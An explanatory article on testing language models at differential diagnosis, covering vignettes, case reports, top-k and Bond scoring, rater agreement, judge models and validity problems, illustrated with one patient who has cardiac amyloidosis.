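# How to Test Language Models on Differential Diagnosis: Vignettes, Case Reports, Clinician Comparisons and Their Validity

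## What a diagnostic test of a language model is meant to show

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reply to text with text. Researchers test how well they diagnose by giving them a written account of a patient and comparing the diseases they name with the disease the patient turned out to have. Doctors often work through the same cases so that the study can compare their results with the model's. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, trace this kind of testing to a 1959 paper in *Science*, in which Ledley and Lusted proposed complex cases as the standard for judging medical computing systems. Developers have since tried every generation of diagnostic software on the difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) publishes.

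A language model's score on a diagnostic test measures its performance on a set of written cases. Most readers want to know whether the model diagnoses patients as well as doctors do, but the score supports that claim only if several further assumptions hold.

### One patient, from complaint to diagnosis

Suppose a 74-year-old man tells his doctor that he has been short of breath on the stairs for two months. The doctor thinks of heart failure, chronic lung disease, anemia and a blood clot in the lungs. These make up her differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the diseases that could explain a patient's findings. *Communication of the Diagnosis* describes it as a "prioritized list of the top possibilities".

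She asks how he sleeps. He says he uses three pillows because lying flat makes him breathless. Heart failure moves to the top of the list. She hears crackles at the base of both lungs. Blood tests show no anemia and a high level of a hormone that strained heart muscle releases. Then an ultrasound scan shows thick, stiff heart walls, and the list grows again because she now has to find the cause of the heart failure. It could be years of high blood pressure, an inherited disease of the heart muscle, or amyloidosis, a build-up of misfolded protein. She asks about his wrists. He had surgery on both some years ago for carpal tunnel syndrome, and that syndrome can be an early sign of amyloidosis. Further scans and laboratory tests confirm one form of the disease, transthyretin amyloidosis.

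*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, describes diagnosis as a cycle. The doctor gathers information, interprets it and forms a working diagnosis, repeating these steps until she judges that she has enough information. Near the end, she checks whether the leading diagnosis accounts for all the findings. She needs enough confidence to choose a treatment, but not certainty, and the patient's response to treatment may lead her to reconsider the other possible diagnoses.

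*Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* (Willis, 2026) describes the same process mathematically. It treats the differential as a set of probabilities and measures the doctor's uncertainty by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each candidate. If the doctor starts with four candidates at 25% each, H is 2 bits. If the answer about the pillows raises heart failure to 70% and leaves the others at 10% each, H falls to 1.36 bits, so the answer has reduced her uncertainty by 0.64 bits. An answer she fully expected would have reduced it by almost nothing, which is why much of the work is choosing what to ask. Few doctors do this arithmetic. They typically update their hypotheses by rules of thumb or familiar patterns, according to *Transforming clinical reasoning*, a January 2026 review.

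### What researchers feed a model and get back

A test needs a written description of the patient. In the simplest design, the description contains everything at once: age, complaint, pillows, crackles, blood results, ultrasound and wrists. The researchers add a prompt, an instruction that asks for the likely diagnoses in order. The model returns a list, sometimes with its reasons. The researchers then compare the list with the reference diagnosis, which the study treats as the right answer (here, transthyretin amyloidosis). Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model released in September 2024, in roughly this way on 143 NEJM cases. Two specialists in internal medicine rated each list from 0 to 5 by how close it came to the reference diagnosis. The researchers also asked the model, in the same conversation, which tests it would order next.

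Five kinds of material supply the cases.

- A vignette is a short patient description that somebody prepared for teaching, an examination or research. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, gave 29 standardized vignettes to 21 models.
- A case report is a published account of one real patient, written after the diagnosis was known. The best-known source is the NEJM's series of clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), in which an expert reasons through a hard case before colleagues reveal the confirmed diagnosis.
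- Atypical cases show a disease with findings that are unusual for it. The National Academies give the example of a heart attack in an older person, which may bring fatigue and confusion in place of chest pain.
- In a step-by-step simulation the model starts with two or three sentences and has to ask for the rest. A second program, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals a finding only on request. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, converted 304 NEJM conferences into exchanges of this kind.
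- Patient records are the notes that staff wrote while caring for real people, e.g., at the triage desk of an emergency department, before anybody knew the answer.

### Internal, construct and external validity

The *Validity* section of the textbook *Bit by Bit* defines validity as the extent to which the results of an experiment support some more general conclusion. Three types of validity matter throughout the literature on diagnostic tests.

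Internal validity concerns the comparison inside the study. The *Checklist for the qualitative evaluation of clinical studies* equates it with confidence that design, conduct and analysis have kept bias out. If the model reads the breathless man's ultrasound report and the doctors do not, the model's higher score may come from the report. Bias can also enter during marking if raters know which lists a computer wrote. In an emergency-department experiment, Brodeur and colleagues hid the source of each list from their two raters and then asked them to guess it. Each rater answered "can't tell" for about 84% of the lists, which is good evidence that the blinding worked.

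*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon, here the ability to diagnose. The paper reviewed 445 benchmarks (standardized tests for language models) and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence about their construct validity. A multiple-choice question about the breathless man, with amyloidosis among the five options, has doubtful construct validity as a test of diagnosis, because his doctor had to think of amyloidosis unprompted.

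Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, checked one such test against hospital data. They took MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination, and matched each question to ten real patient notes that involved the same drug or diagnosis. Then they computed

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the exam question).

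If success on a question guaranteed success with similar patients, α would be 1. It was 0.29 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 0.56 for Meta's Llama 3. Both values are close to the models' overall accuracy on the real cases (0.28 and 0.48), so a correct exam answer was of little use in predicting whether a model would succeed with similar patients. GPT-4 also scored higher than Llama 3 on the exam (71% to 54%) but lower on the patient notes. These results call for caution because GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, matching cases by their answer alone is crude, and both models are several generations old. The results help in judging the exam as a test but provide little evidence of what current models can do.

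A study's result has external validity if it also holds for other persons, settings, times and measures, according to Cook and Campbell's classic account, which *How to Assess the External Validity and Model Validity of Therapeutic Trials* summarizes. That paper separates applying a result to other people from applying it to real-life situations, a distinction that is also useful for diagnosis. A model that does well on rare heart diseases from a teaching hospital may do worse in a village practice, where most breathless patients have a common condition. It may also do worse with the same patient if his history comes out over three appointments and half of it comes from his wife.

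### The argument from score to bedside

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general form of the reasoning as M(F) ∧ A → I. The measurement M(F), a set of scores for the models F, supports an inference I only together with additional assumptions A. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the inference to a bridge whose spans are its steps, an image they take from the test theorist Michael Kane. One failed step may be enough to break the inference, even if the others are sound.

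Headlines tend to leave A out. When *Science* published the study by Brodeur and colleagues in April 2026, the press release announced that the model had "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro, one of the researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected that the task had been to write second-opinion lists of diagnoses, with no real-time decisions and no management of patients. Written out in full, the argument that such a headline compresses begins with an observation, that the model scored higher than doctors on this test, and adds six premises:

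1. The cases resemble the patients for whom the model is intended.
2. The model had not seen the answers.
3. The scoring captures a useful diagnosis.
4. The result survives other prompts and repeated runs.
5. The doctors had a fair test.
6. Skill on supplied text carries over to care.

Therefore the model diagnoses patients better than doctors do.

A study with a false premise can still be useful. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing the conclusion until the evidence supports it. For example, it may be true and worth knowing that a model is better than general practitioners at naming the disease in difficult published cases, even if the broad claim fails.

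**The cases resemble the intended patients.** A test's case mix is its distribution of diseases, severities and healthy people. The premise is false if this mix differs from the clinic's in ways that change the score. Journals choose cases for difficulty and teaching value. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their 304 cases include no healthy patients and no benign syndromes, so they could not measure how often a system finds disease where there is none. A program that answered "amyloidosis" for every breathless person would get full marks on a collection of amyloidosis cases but would misdiagnose most breathless patients in a clinic.

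**The model had not seen the answers.** The text a language model learns from may include a published case together with its solution or a later discussion of it. A model with web access may also find the case during the test. Researchers call either problem data contamination. The premise is then false, and a correct answer may come from recall rather than diagnosis. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*, an August 2025 article, cites a finding that GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished vignettes than on published internal medicine cases. Recall would explain the difference, but the unpublished vignettes may also have been harder.

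**The scoring should reflect how useful a diagnosis is.** For the breathless man, "heart failure" is correct but incomplete, because that answer alone would not get him the specific drugs for transthyretin amyloidosis. Giving it full credit would overstate the model's usefulness, and so would accepting a list that ranks the right disease ninth, behind eight that call for needless tests. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the same problem in image recognition, where a well-known contest marks an answer correct if any of five guesses is right. A program can label a photograph of a miniature schnauzer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" and receive full credit.

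**The result survives other prompts and repeated runs.** Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can produce a different list of diagnoses on a second run, and Bean and colleagues note that small changes in wording also affect answers. The premise is false if a rephrased prompt or a second run would reverse the ranking of the model and the doctors. Such a reversal is more likely when the sample is small. In the *Science* study, the model named the correct diagnosis at triage for 67% of 76 patients and the better of two doctors did so for 55%, a gap of about nine patients. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

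A comparison with doctors is unfair if they had less information than the model, less time, fewer tools than in their own practice, or the wrong specialty for the cases. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors, 17 of them in primary care and the rest hospital generalists, and barred them from using search engines because the published solutions are online. But doctors at work look things up, ask colleagues and refer patients to specialists, and the researchers wonder whether a whole hospital team would be a better standard of comparison. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a September 2026 critique, argues that text-only tests make doctors compete on the AI's "home turf" and that the resulting conclusions are scientifically invalid. This seems too strong. A text-only test can be a sound comparison of how well doctors and models diagnose from text, but problems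 arise when the result is extended to the bedside.

Skill on supplied text does not carry over to care if the hard part of the diagnosis was getting the text. Whoever wrote up the breathless man had already asked about the pillows, heard the crackles and thought of the wrists, and a writer who knows the answer can hardly help choosing details that point to it. Nor does the skill carry over if a better list of diagnoses changes nothing for the patient. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon quoted by the Science Media Centre, warned that a good list is "not the same as improving patient care". Brodeur and colleagues say of their own experiment that decisions in an emergency department often center on triage, where the patient goes next and immediate treatment, rather than on diagnostic accuracy.

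## How an answer is scored as correct

Suppose a model reads the breathless man's file and lists five diagnoses: heart disease from high blood pressure, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, transthyretin amyloidosis, chronic lung disease and a clot in the lungs. The reference diagnosis is transthyretin amyloidosis, which is third on the list. The model fails if the researchers count only the first entry, but gets full marks if they accept the right disease anywhere on the list. Published studies use both of these rules and several others, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which rule the study used.

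### Top-k accuracy and the Bond score

Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first k diagnoses listed. If rᵢ is its position on the list for case i, then over N cases

top-k accuracy = (number of cases with rᵢ ≤ k) / N.

The list above counts as a failure under top-1 scoring and a success under top-3 or top-5. Top-1 is suitable when someone will act on a single answer. A larger k makes sense if a doctor will read the whole list and test for the candidate diagnoses.

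Top-k accuracy treats every diagnosis as right or wrong. The Bond score, which William Bond and colleagues introduced in 2012 to compare an earlier generation of diagnostic software, also gives credit for near misses:

- 5: the list contains the reference diagnosis
- 4: it contains something very close but not exact
- 3: it contains something closely related that might have helped
- 2: it contains something related but unlikely to help
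- 0: nothing on the list is close

The scale has no 1, and position on the list does not matter.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) report results for o1-preview's 143 NEJM lists under three scoring rules in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the version of their study published in *Science*.

| What counts as success | Share of cases | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
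| The reference diagnosis is first | 52% | 44 to 61% |
| The reference diagnosis is anywhere on the list | 78.3% | 70.7 to 84.8% |
| The list has at least a potentially helpful diagnosis | 97.9% | 94.0 to 99.6% |

The model's outputs are the same in every row. In about 37 cases it listed the right disease but ranked something else above it, and in another 28 it listed only a near miss. A newspaper could accurately report either that the model is right half the time or that it is helpful in 98% of cases. Other results in the same paper, including the emergency-department figures, use a fourth rule, a Bond score of 4 or 5, so the 67% at triage should not be compared with the 78.3%.

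A list of diagnoses can get a perfect Bond score of 5 even when the correct diagnosis is not ranked first. In one case from the 2024 preprint by Brodeur and colleagues, the patient had a skin infection with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals or fish. The model named cutaneous anthrax as the most likely diagnosis, put tularemia second and the correct infection third. The raters followed the rules of the scale in giving the list a 5, and the preprint presents the case as one that the model diagnosed correctly.

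### Synonyms and level of detail

Raters also have to decide when two names mean the same disease. A doctor or a competent judge model will easily match synonyms such as "Hodgkin's disease" and "Hodgkin lymphoma". Differences in level of detail are harder to judge, because diseases come in nested categories. For the breathless man, a model could answer "heart failure", "cardiac amyloidosis" or "transthyretin amyloidosis". All three are true, but "cardiac amyloidosis" could also mean another form of the disease that doctors treat with chemotherapy.

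Many studies score a diagnosis by how it would affect the patient's care. In *ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis Lists for Complex Case–Derived Clinical Vignettes*, a 2023 study, two physicians accepted a diagnosis if it was exact or close enough to "enable prompt and appropriate treatment". This criterion is a sensible test of usefulness, but the score depends on the rater's view of treatment. A rater who expects a specialist to order amyloid typing tests anyway might accept "cardiac amyloidosis", while a stricter rater might not. Two studies can therefore report different accuracies for the same answers even when neither contains an error.

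### Long lists and the enumeration objection

Adding a disease to a list never lowers the list's Bond score, and adding one at the end never lowers its top-k accuracy. Under a top-10 rule, a model that lists ten diseases has more chances of a match than a doctor who lists three.

The blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, presses this point against the *Science* paper in a text also submitted to the journal as a letter. The prompt for the NEJM cases set no limit on the length of the list. On 101 cases for which an earlier study had physician results, o1-preview's accuracy was 66.3% for top-1 and 81.2% for top-10, and allenlimd attributes the 15-point difference to enumeration rather than precision. (If those 101 cases all belong to the 143, the model was right first in only about eight of the other 42, so the 66.3% and the 52%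 probably come from different markings.)

The same objection applies to rubrics, which are marking schemes that award points for particular items or describe what each grade requires. In one experiment on managing patients, o1-preview scored 89% and doctors using conventional resources scored 34%. According to allenlimd, one question in that rubric offered 19 points across 22 items for investigating a patient's weight loss. Ordering a CT scan and asking whether the patient could afford food earned one point each, and the rubric deducted no points for unnecessary tests. The ratings of test plans for the NEJM cases had a similar weakness. For a patient with Crohn's disease, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the raters marked the plan "helpful".

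There is good evidence that longer lists don't explain the models' lead over clinicians in diagnosis. List length cannot affect top-1 accuracy, and Brodeur and colleagues report that the model beat the physicians on the 101 cases by top-1 as well as top-10. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, found the same pattern with AMIE, a Google model built for diagnostic reasoning, on 302 NEJM cases. AMIE ranked the right disease first in 29.2% of cases, and unassisted clinicians did so in 15.9%. The clinicians had to list at least three diagnoses and typically listed six, so the researchers also cut AMIE's list in each case to the length of the clinician's. The shortened lists still included the right disease in 59.4% of cases, compared with 59.1% for the full lists of ten. A shortened list cannot do better than the full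 one, so these two figures must also come from separate markings, but shortening the lists evidently had very little effect on AMIE's score.

In the emergency-department experiment, no list had more than five diagnoses, and the model still led at triage. (The letter describes the right diagnosis as being at the top of the list, but the score counted an exact or very close match anywhere among the five.) Long lists may therefore explain part of a model's lead in naming diseases, but not all of it. The objection applies much more strongly to the 89% and 34% scores, because they depend on a checklist with few deductions.

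One remedy is to measure what a list wrongly includes. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, a 2020 evaluation of the Babylon symptom checker, reported both recall, the share of relevant diseases that a list contains, and precision, the share of listed diseases that are relevant. Padding a list tends to raise recall and lower precision. Three doctors also graded each list as a whole without knowing its source, and could grade it "poor" if it included a disease completely unrelated to the symptoms. McDuff and colleagues similarly asked raters how appropriate each list was. AMIE's lists averaged 4.34 out of 5 and those of unassisted clinicians 3.74, which is further evidence that the extra entries were not just padding.

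### What kappa adds to agreement

Somebody has to decide whether a list contains the diagnosis, and two doctors will sometimes disagree. Studies usually report how often the raters gave the same mark. That figure is misleading if almost every answer gets the same mark anyway. Two raters who each gave full marks to a random 90% of answers would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without reading any. Kappa subtracts this expected agreement:

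κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each mark. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, two doctors rated o1-preview's test plans for the NEJM cases as unhelpful, helpful or exactly right. They agreed on 113 of 130 plans, or 87%, yet kappa was only 0.26. Solving the formula for the missing term gives

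pₑ = (0.87 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.82.

Chance alone would have produced 82% agreement, and the doctors achieved about a quarter of the remaining 18 percentage points. For example, suppose one doctor marked down 13 plans and the other 12, with only four in common. They would agree on 113 of the 130 plans, and kappa would be 0.25.

The researchers attribute the low value to class imbalance, meaning that most plans got the top mark. This explanation is right. Both doctors evidently thought most plans were good, which supports the headline result that the model chose the correct test in 87.5% of cases. But they agreed little about which plans fell short, so the study is weak evidence about when the model orders the wrong tests.

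The 82% is exact only for unweighted kappa. The preprint specifies linear weighting, which counts marks one step apart as half an agreement. If all 17 disagreements were one step apart, observed agreement would rise to 93% and expected agreement to 91%, leaving the same small margin. The raters' scores for the differentials themselves are more reassuring. They agreed on 84% of lists, slightly less than for the test plans, but kappa was higher, at 0.66, because the scores varied more.

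### When a model does the marking

Two doctors can rate 143 lists, but a comparison of many systems may produce thousands. Researchers then often use a judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference diagnosis. SDBench, the benchmark in which Nori and colleagues make the test-taker ask for findings before committing to one diagnosis, relies on OpenAI's o3 for this. The judge has the full case file as well as the reference diagnosis, and it follows a rubric that physicians wrote:

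| Score | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 5 | Clinically identical to the reference diagnosis, or correct and more specific |
| 4 | Core disease right, a secondary detail missing or slightly wrong, treatment largely unchanged |
| 3 | Right general category, but a major error in cause, site or type, or an unrelated diagnosis added |
| 2 | Superficial resemblance only, such as a manifestation without its cause |
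| 1 | No meaningful overlap |

An answer passes if it scores 4 or 5. "Heart failure" for the breathless man would presumably get a 2, since it names a manifestation but not the cause. A test-taker also cannot pass by listing several possibilities, because adding an unrelated diagnosis to the correct one lowers the score to 3. SDBench's scoring is therefore stricter than the scoring behind the 78.3% in the *Science* study, which counted the right disease anywhere on a list.

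To check the judge, physicians at Microsoft graded 56 answers from the best-performing system and 56 from human doctors. For pass or fail grades, kappa between the judge and the physicians was 0.70 on the system's answers and 0.87 on the doctors'. This gap is weak evidence that the judge was less reliable on the system's answers. The judge and the physicians disagreed on five of the 112 answers, and three disagreements about the system and two about the doctors would produce both values. Kappa is lower for the system mainly because most of its answers passed, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

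In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the judge had been too strict. The judge and the best-performing system both ran on o3, and a model might give higher marks to answers that resemble its own. The judge's strictness is evidence against this bias, but five disagreements are a small sample, and the physicians checked its marks for only one of the systems. These details come from the 2025 preprint. *Science* published the study in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

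Other studies support using judge models, within limits. McDuff and colleagues found that automated and human marking gave broadly similar top-k curves for AMIE, and that three judge models gave similar trends in comparisons of AMIE with GPT-4. But their estimates for GPT-4 differed from an earlier study's estimates for the same 70 cases. A judge model's ranking can therefore be sound even if its percentages can't be compared with those from another study.

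Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, used a judge to rate second opinions on factual grounding, reasoning, management and safety as well as diagnosis. They calibrated the judge on each criterion against physicians' ratings of reports on 110 cases. The judge then marked 3,040 reports on 190 other cases. Calibration is more necessary for "coherent reasoning" than for a diagnosis, because reasoning has no confirmed answer to compare with.

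### The 80% failure rate

Lenient scoring can make a model look better than it is, and very strict scoring can have the opposite effect. The study by Rao and colleagues, which appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, tested 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a reference work for doctors. The hospital group behind the study summarized the results in Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. Every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information, and every model failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. (The paper is a little more guarded and says that the failure rate for differentials "often" exceeded 0.80.)

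The researchers gave each model the case in stages, with questions about the differential, tests, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous topics. They ran every vignette three times and collected 16,254 responses. They kept web search and any optional reasoning setting off, so some models ran below their full ability.

The questions were select-all-that-apply. A model answered in free text, and a medical student matched its answer to the options in the manual's key. The answer got full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. The failure rate is the share of questions "not answered fully correctly". Suppose the correct options for the breathless man were heart failure, chronic lung disease, anemia and a clot in the lungs. A model that named all four but added an incorrect option, say asthma, would fail, and so would a model that named none.

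Under such a rule, a question with more options is harder to get fully right. If a model judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would be fully correct in only 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of attempts and fail the other 80%. A final diagnosis usually has a single right answer, so part of the contrast between 90% success and 80% failure may come from the format. In the researchers' own regression, accuracy was only about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final-diagnosis questions.

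An overlong list fails in the same way as a short one, so the failure rate cannot support Rao and colleagues' conclusion that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" where clinicians would preserve uncertainty. No doctors took the test, and the researchers say they did not design it for comparison with clinicians. The marking adds some uncertainty. Nine medical students shared the work, but only one graded each response, so the study has no kappa for agreement between graders. Different students usually marked the three runs of a vignette, however, and the small variation between runs is indirect evidence that they were consistent. The study does establish that the models did worse on differentials than on final diagnoses, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the scoring.

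### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues also combined the five question types into a single score, PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's accuracy for each type on one of five axes that radiate from a center, join the points into a polygon, and divide its area by that of the pentagon that perfect accuracy would produce. They say this score, unlike an average, rewards balanced performance across the question types.

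With equally spaced axes, two neighboring accuracies a and b enclose a triangle of area ½ab sin 72°. Adding the five triangles and dividing by the perfect pentagon gives

P = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5,

where r₁ to r₅ are the accuracies in the order of the axes. A model with 80% on every axis scores 0.64. A model with four perfect results and one zero has the same average but scores 0.60, so there is a penalty for an uneven profile. The penalty is unreliable, however, because each result is multiplied only by its two neighbors. Three profiles with an average of 81% show the problem:

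| Accuracies in axis order | PrIME-LLM score |
|---|---|
| 81, 81, 81, 81, 81 | 0.656 |
| 95, 60, 95, 60, 95 | 0.637 |
| 95, 95, 95, 60, 60 | 0.661 |

The second and third rows contain the same five results. The model scores below the balanced profile when its weak results are apart and above it when they are adjacent. An uneven profile scores lower on average across all possible orders, but in this example the order affects the score more than the imbalance does. The paper lists the two weakest areas, the differential and diagnostic testing, next to each other. If the plot follows that order, they lower the score as little as possible.

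The researchers also value PrIME-LLM because it separates models more widely. Overall accuracy ran from 0.81 to 0.90, and PrIME-LLM from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. Most of the extra spread comes from multiplying accuracies, since squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures rank the models almost identically (Spearman correlation 0.98), so PrIME-LLM adds little information beyond plain accuracy.

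An 80% failure rate on the differential would limit a model's PrIME-LLM score to 0.68, even if it got everything else right. Grok 4 scored 0.78, which requires at least 45% accuracy on the differential even with perfect accuracy elsewhere. The polygon must therefore use a more lenient measure than the failure rate does, with credit for partly correct answers.

### Diagnoses that a doctor cannot afford to miss

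The breathless man's first list should include a clot in the lungs, although he did not have one, because a clot can kill quickly and the doctor has to rule it out. Including it does not raise top-k accuracy or the Bond score. Brodeur and colleagues therefore counted such "cannot-miss" diagnoses separately in 18 simulated teaching cases. They gave the model only the information available at triage and compared its differential with a list of dangerous diseases that three internists had verified for an earlier study. In the median case, o1-preview included 92% of them, which was not significantly better than GPT-4, fully trained doctors or doctors in training. On the full set of 20 cases, its written reasoning had received a perfect score in 78 of 80 ratings, compared with 28 of 80 for the fully trained doctors. The model therefore explained cases much better than these doctors but was not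 demonstrably better at catching dangerous diseases, though 18 cases are too few to rule out a moderate advantage.

Counting cannot-miss diagnoses again favors long lists. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) combines the count with a judgment about priorities. The scoring key for each case names acceptable alternatives and "dangerous mimics", and the rater considers only what the test-taker could have known at that point. The rater gives the lowest of five grades to a list that misses a critical disease despite the available evidence, but does not mark down a defensible list just because the eventual diagnosis was not first. For example, before the breathless man's ultrasound, a list that began with heart disease from high blood pressure could still earn a good grade. The scheme requires a separate key for every case and every stage,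 and it grades answers against the key-writers' opinion of a reasonable list rather than a confirmed disease.

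## Written vignettes as test cases

A clinician writing a vignette usually picks a disease first, then recalls how it typically presents and invents a patient to match. The vignette is a paragraph or two long and gives the patient's age, complaint, history, examination findings and test results in the order doctors use when they present cases to one another. It ends with a question, with or without a list of possible answers.

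### Three sources of vignettes

Examinations supply the largest collections of vignettes. Each exam question tests whether a student knows one particular point, so its author includes little that isn't relevant to that point. The best models now answer nearly all of these questions correctly. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on the 1,273 test questions of MedQA, and the top two scored 94.7%, against an expert baseline of 87%. On Japan's national medical examination, four leading models of 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2%, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. When scores are this high, an examination can no longer rank the best models. The top four in the MedQA comparison, for example, had overlapping confidence intervals.

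Researchers also invent cases, which lets them choose the diseases, the setting and the language. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) used 150 synthetic Polish-language primary care cases to test Doctorina, a medical chatbot. The developers of the symptom checker Avey wrote what they call the largest suite of vignettes in their field, had it peer reviewed and made it public (*Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*). In both studies, developers tested their own products. Peer review and publication help because they let outsiders check whether the cases favor the product.

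The third source is real encounters, shortened into vignettes. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used patients whose triage had gone wrong seriously enough to be reported to the authorities. The symptom checker triaged 91% of them correctly. Real cases are still selected before testing. Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CLINICALMC*, started with 6,947 Chinese hospital records and removed 1,841 that lacked key information, such as the diagnosis, and then 927 that ended in the patient's death. After removing duplicates and checking quality, they had 1,275. They also dropped every case labeled "undiagnosed" from a second, English-language collection. These exclusions suit a benchmark that follows patients from admission to discharge, but they leave only patients with complete files, a firm diagnosis and a good outcome.

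### The 2015 audit of symptom checkers

The standard way of testing with vignettes is older than chatbots. In *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) tested 23 free symptom-checking websites and apps. Comstock reported in *BMJ* at the time that eleven offered both a diagnosis and advice on where to seek care, eight offered only a diagnosis, and four offered only advice.

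The researchers compiled 45 vignettes from a medical website and teaching materials for health professionals. Fifteen described emergencies, such as a clot in the lungs; fifteen described non-urgent problems that need a doctor, such as a middle-ear infection; and fifteen described complaints that people can treat themselves, such as a cold. Two physicians independently decided the right level of care for each case and discussed their disagreements. A person not otherwise involved in the study then typed the cases into the programs.

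| Outcome | Share correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis listed first | 34% | 31 to 37% |
| Right diagnosis in the first 20 | 58% | 55 to 62% |
| Right level of care, all cases | 57% | 52 to 61% |
| Right level of care, emergencies | 80% | 75 to 86% |
| Right level of care, non-urgent cases | 55% | 47 to 63% |
| Right level of care, self-care cases | 33% | 26 to 40% |

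The diagnostic results come from 770 evaluations and the triage results from 532. In a follow-up on 43 vignettes, physicians listed the right diagnosis first in 72.1% of cases, according to the review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*.

The overall triage figure of 57% depends on the equal split between the three groups. Suppose that 10% of a program's real users had emergencies, 30% had non-urgent problems and 60% could look after themselves. With this case mix and the same success rate in each group, the programs would be right for about 44% of users (0.10 × 80 + 0.30 × 55 + 0.60 × 33).

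Most later studies copied the design. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, argue that ten years of criticism had not produced a better standard, and propose one. Evaluators would define the intended users, sample real cases in proportion to how often those users have each complaint, and have two panels of physicians agree on the answers. Kopka and Feufel keep 45 as the minimum number of vignettes because one person can enter that many by hand. A program can send thousands of vignettes to a language model, so tests of language models need not be this small.

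### What vignettes do well

A vignette comes with a reference diagnosis, so researchers can score answers immediately. With a real patient, they may wait months for a biopsy or never learn the diagnosis. Vignettes also let researchers give everyone the same cases. Nkansah and colleagues compared eight physicians, four general-purpose models and two separate runs of their own product this way, which would be hard to arrange in a clinic. Researchers can also remove the blood results or change the patient's sex while leaving the rest of the case the same. And because a vignette need not come from a publication, its author can keep it private, as Goh and colleagues did with the six vignettes in their trial with doctors.

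Written test cases cost very little to run. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $60.60 to put 3,076 questions to twelve models, or about a sixth of a cent per answer. The low cost probably helps explain why vignettes and exam questions are so common even where patient data would be more informative. Only 13 of 41 studies in Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues' review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (2026) checked models against clinicians' assessments using real patient data.

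### The same patient as a vignette and in his own words

An examiner might write up the breathless man like this:

> A 74-year-old man presents with two months of progressive exertional dyspnea and three-pillow orthopnea. He has no history of hypertension. He has had bilateral carpal tunnel release. He has bibasilar crackles on examination. An electrocardiogram shows low-voltage QRS complexes, and echocardiography shows concentric left ventricular thickening.

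Almost every phrase narrows the diagnosis.

| Phrase | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| "exertional dyspnea and three-pillow orthopnea" | Breathless on effort and when lying flat, a pairing that strongly suggests heart failure |
| "no history of hypertension" | Removes the most common reason for thick heart walls |
| "notable for bilateral carpal tunnel release" | Points to amyloidosis, and "notable" announces that the wrists matter |
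| "low-voltage QRS complexes" beside "thickening" | Thick muscle should give a strong electrical signal, so a weak one suggests that something other than muscle has thickened the wall |

The last two rows are enough for anybody who has learned the combination. Here is how the man might describe himself:

> It's the stairs, mostly. I get to the top and I have to stand there. My wife says since the summer, but I think it's longer. I had a chest infection in the spring and never really got over it. I sleep propped up now, that's for my back. I used to smoke. And my knee's bad, so I don't walk like I did.

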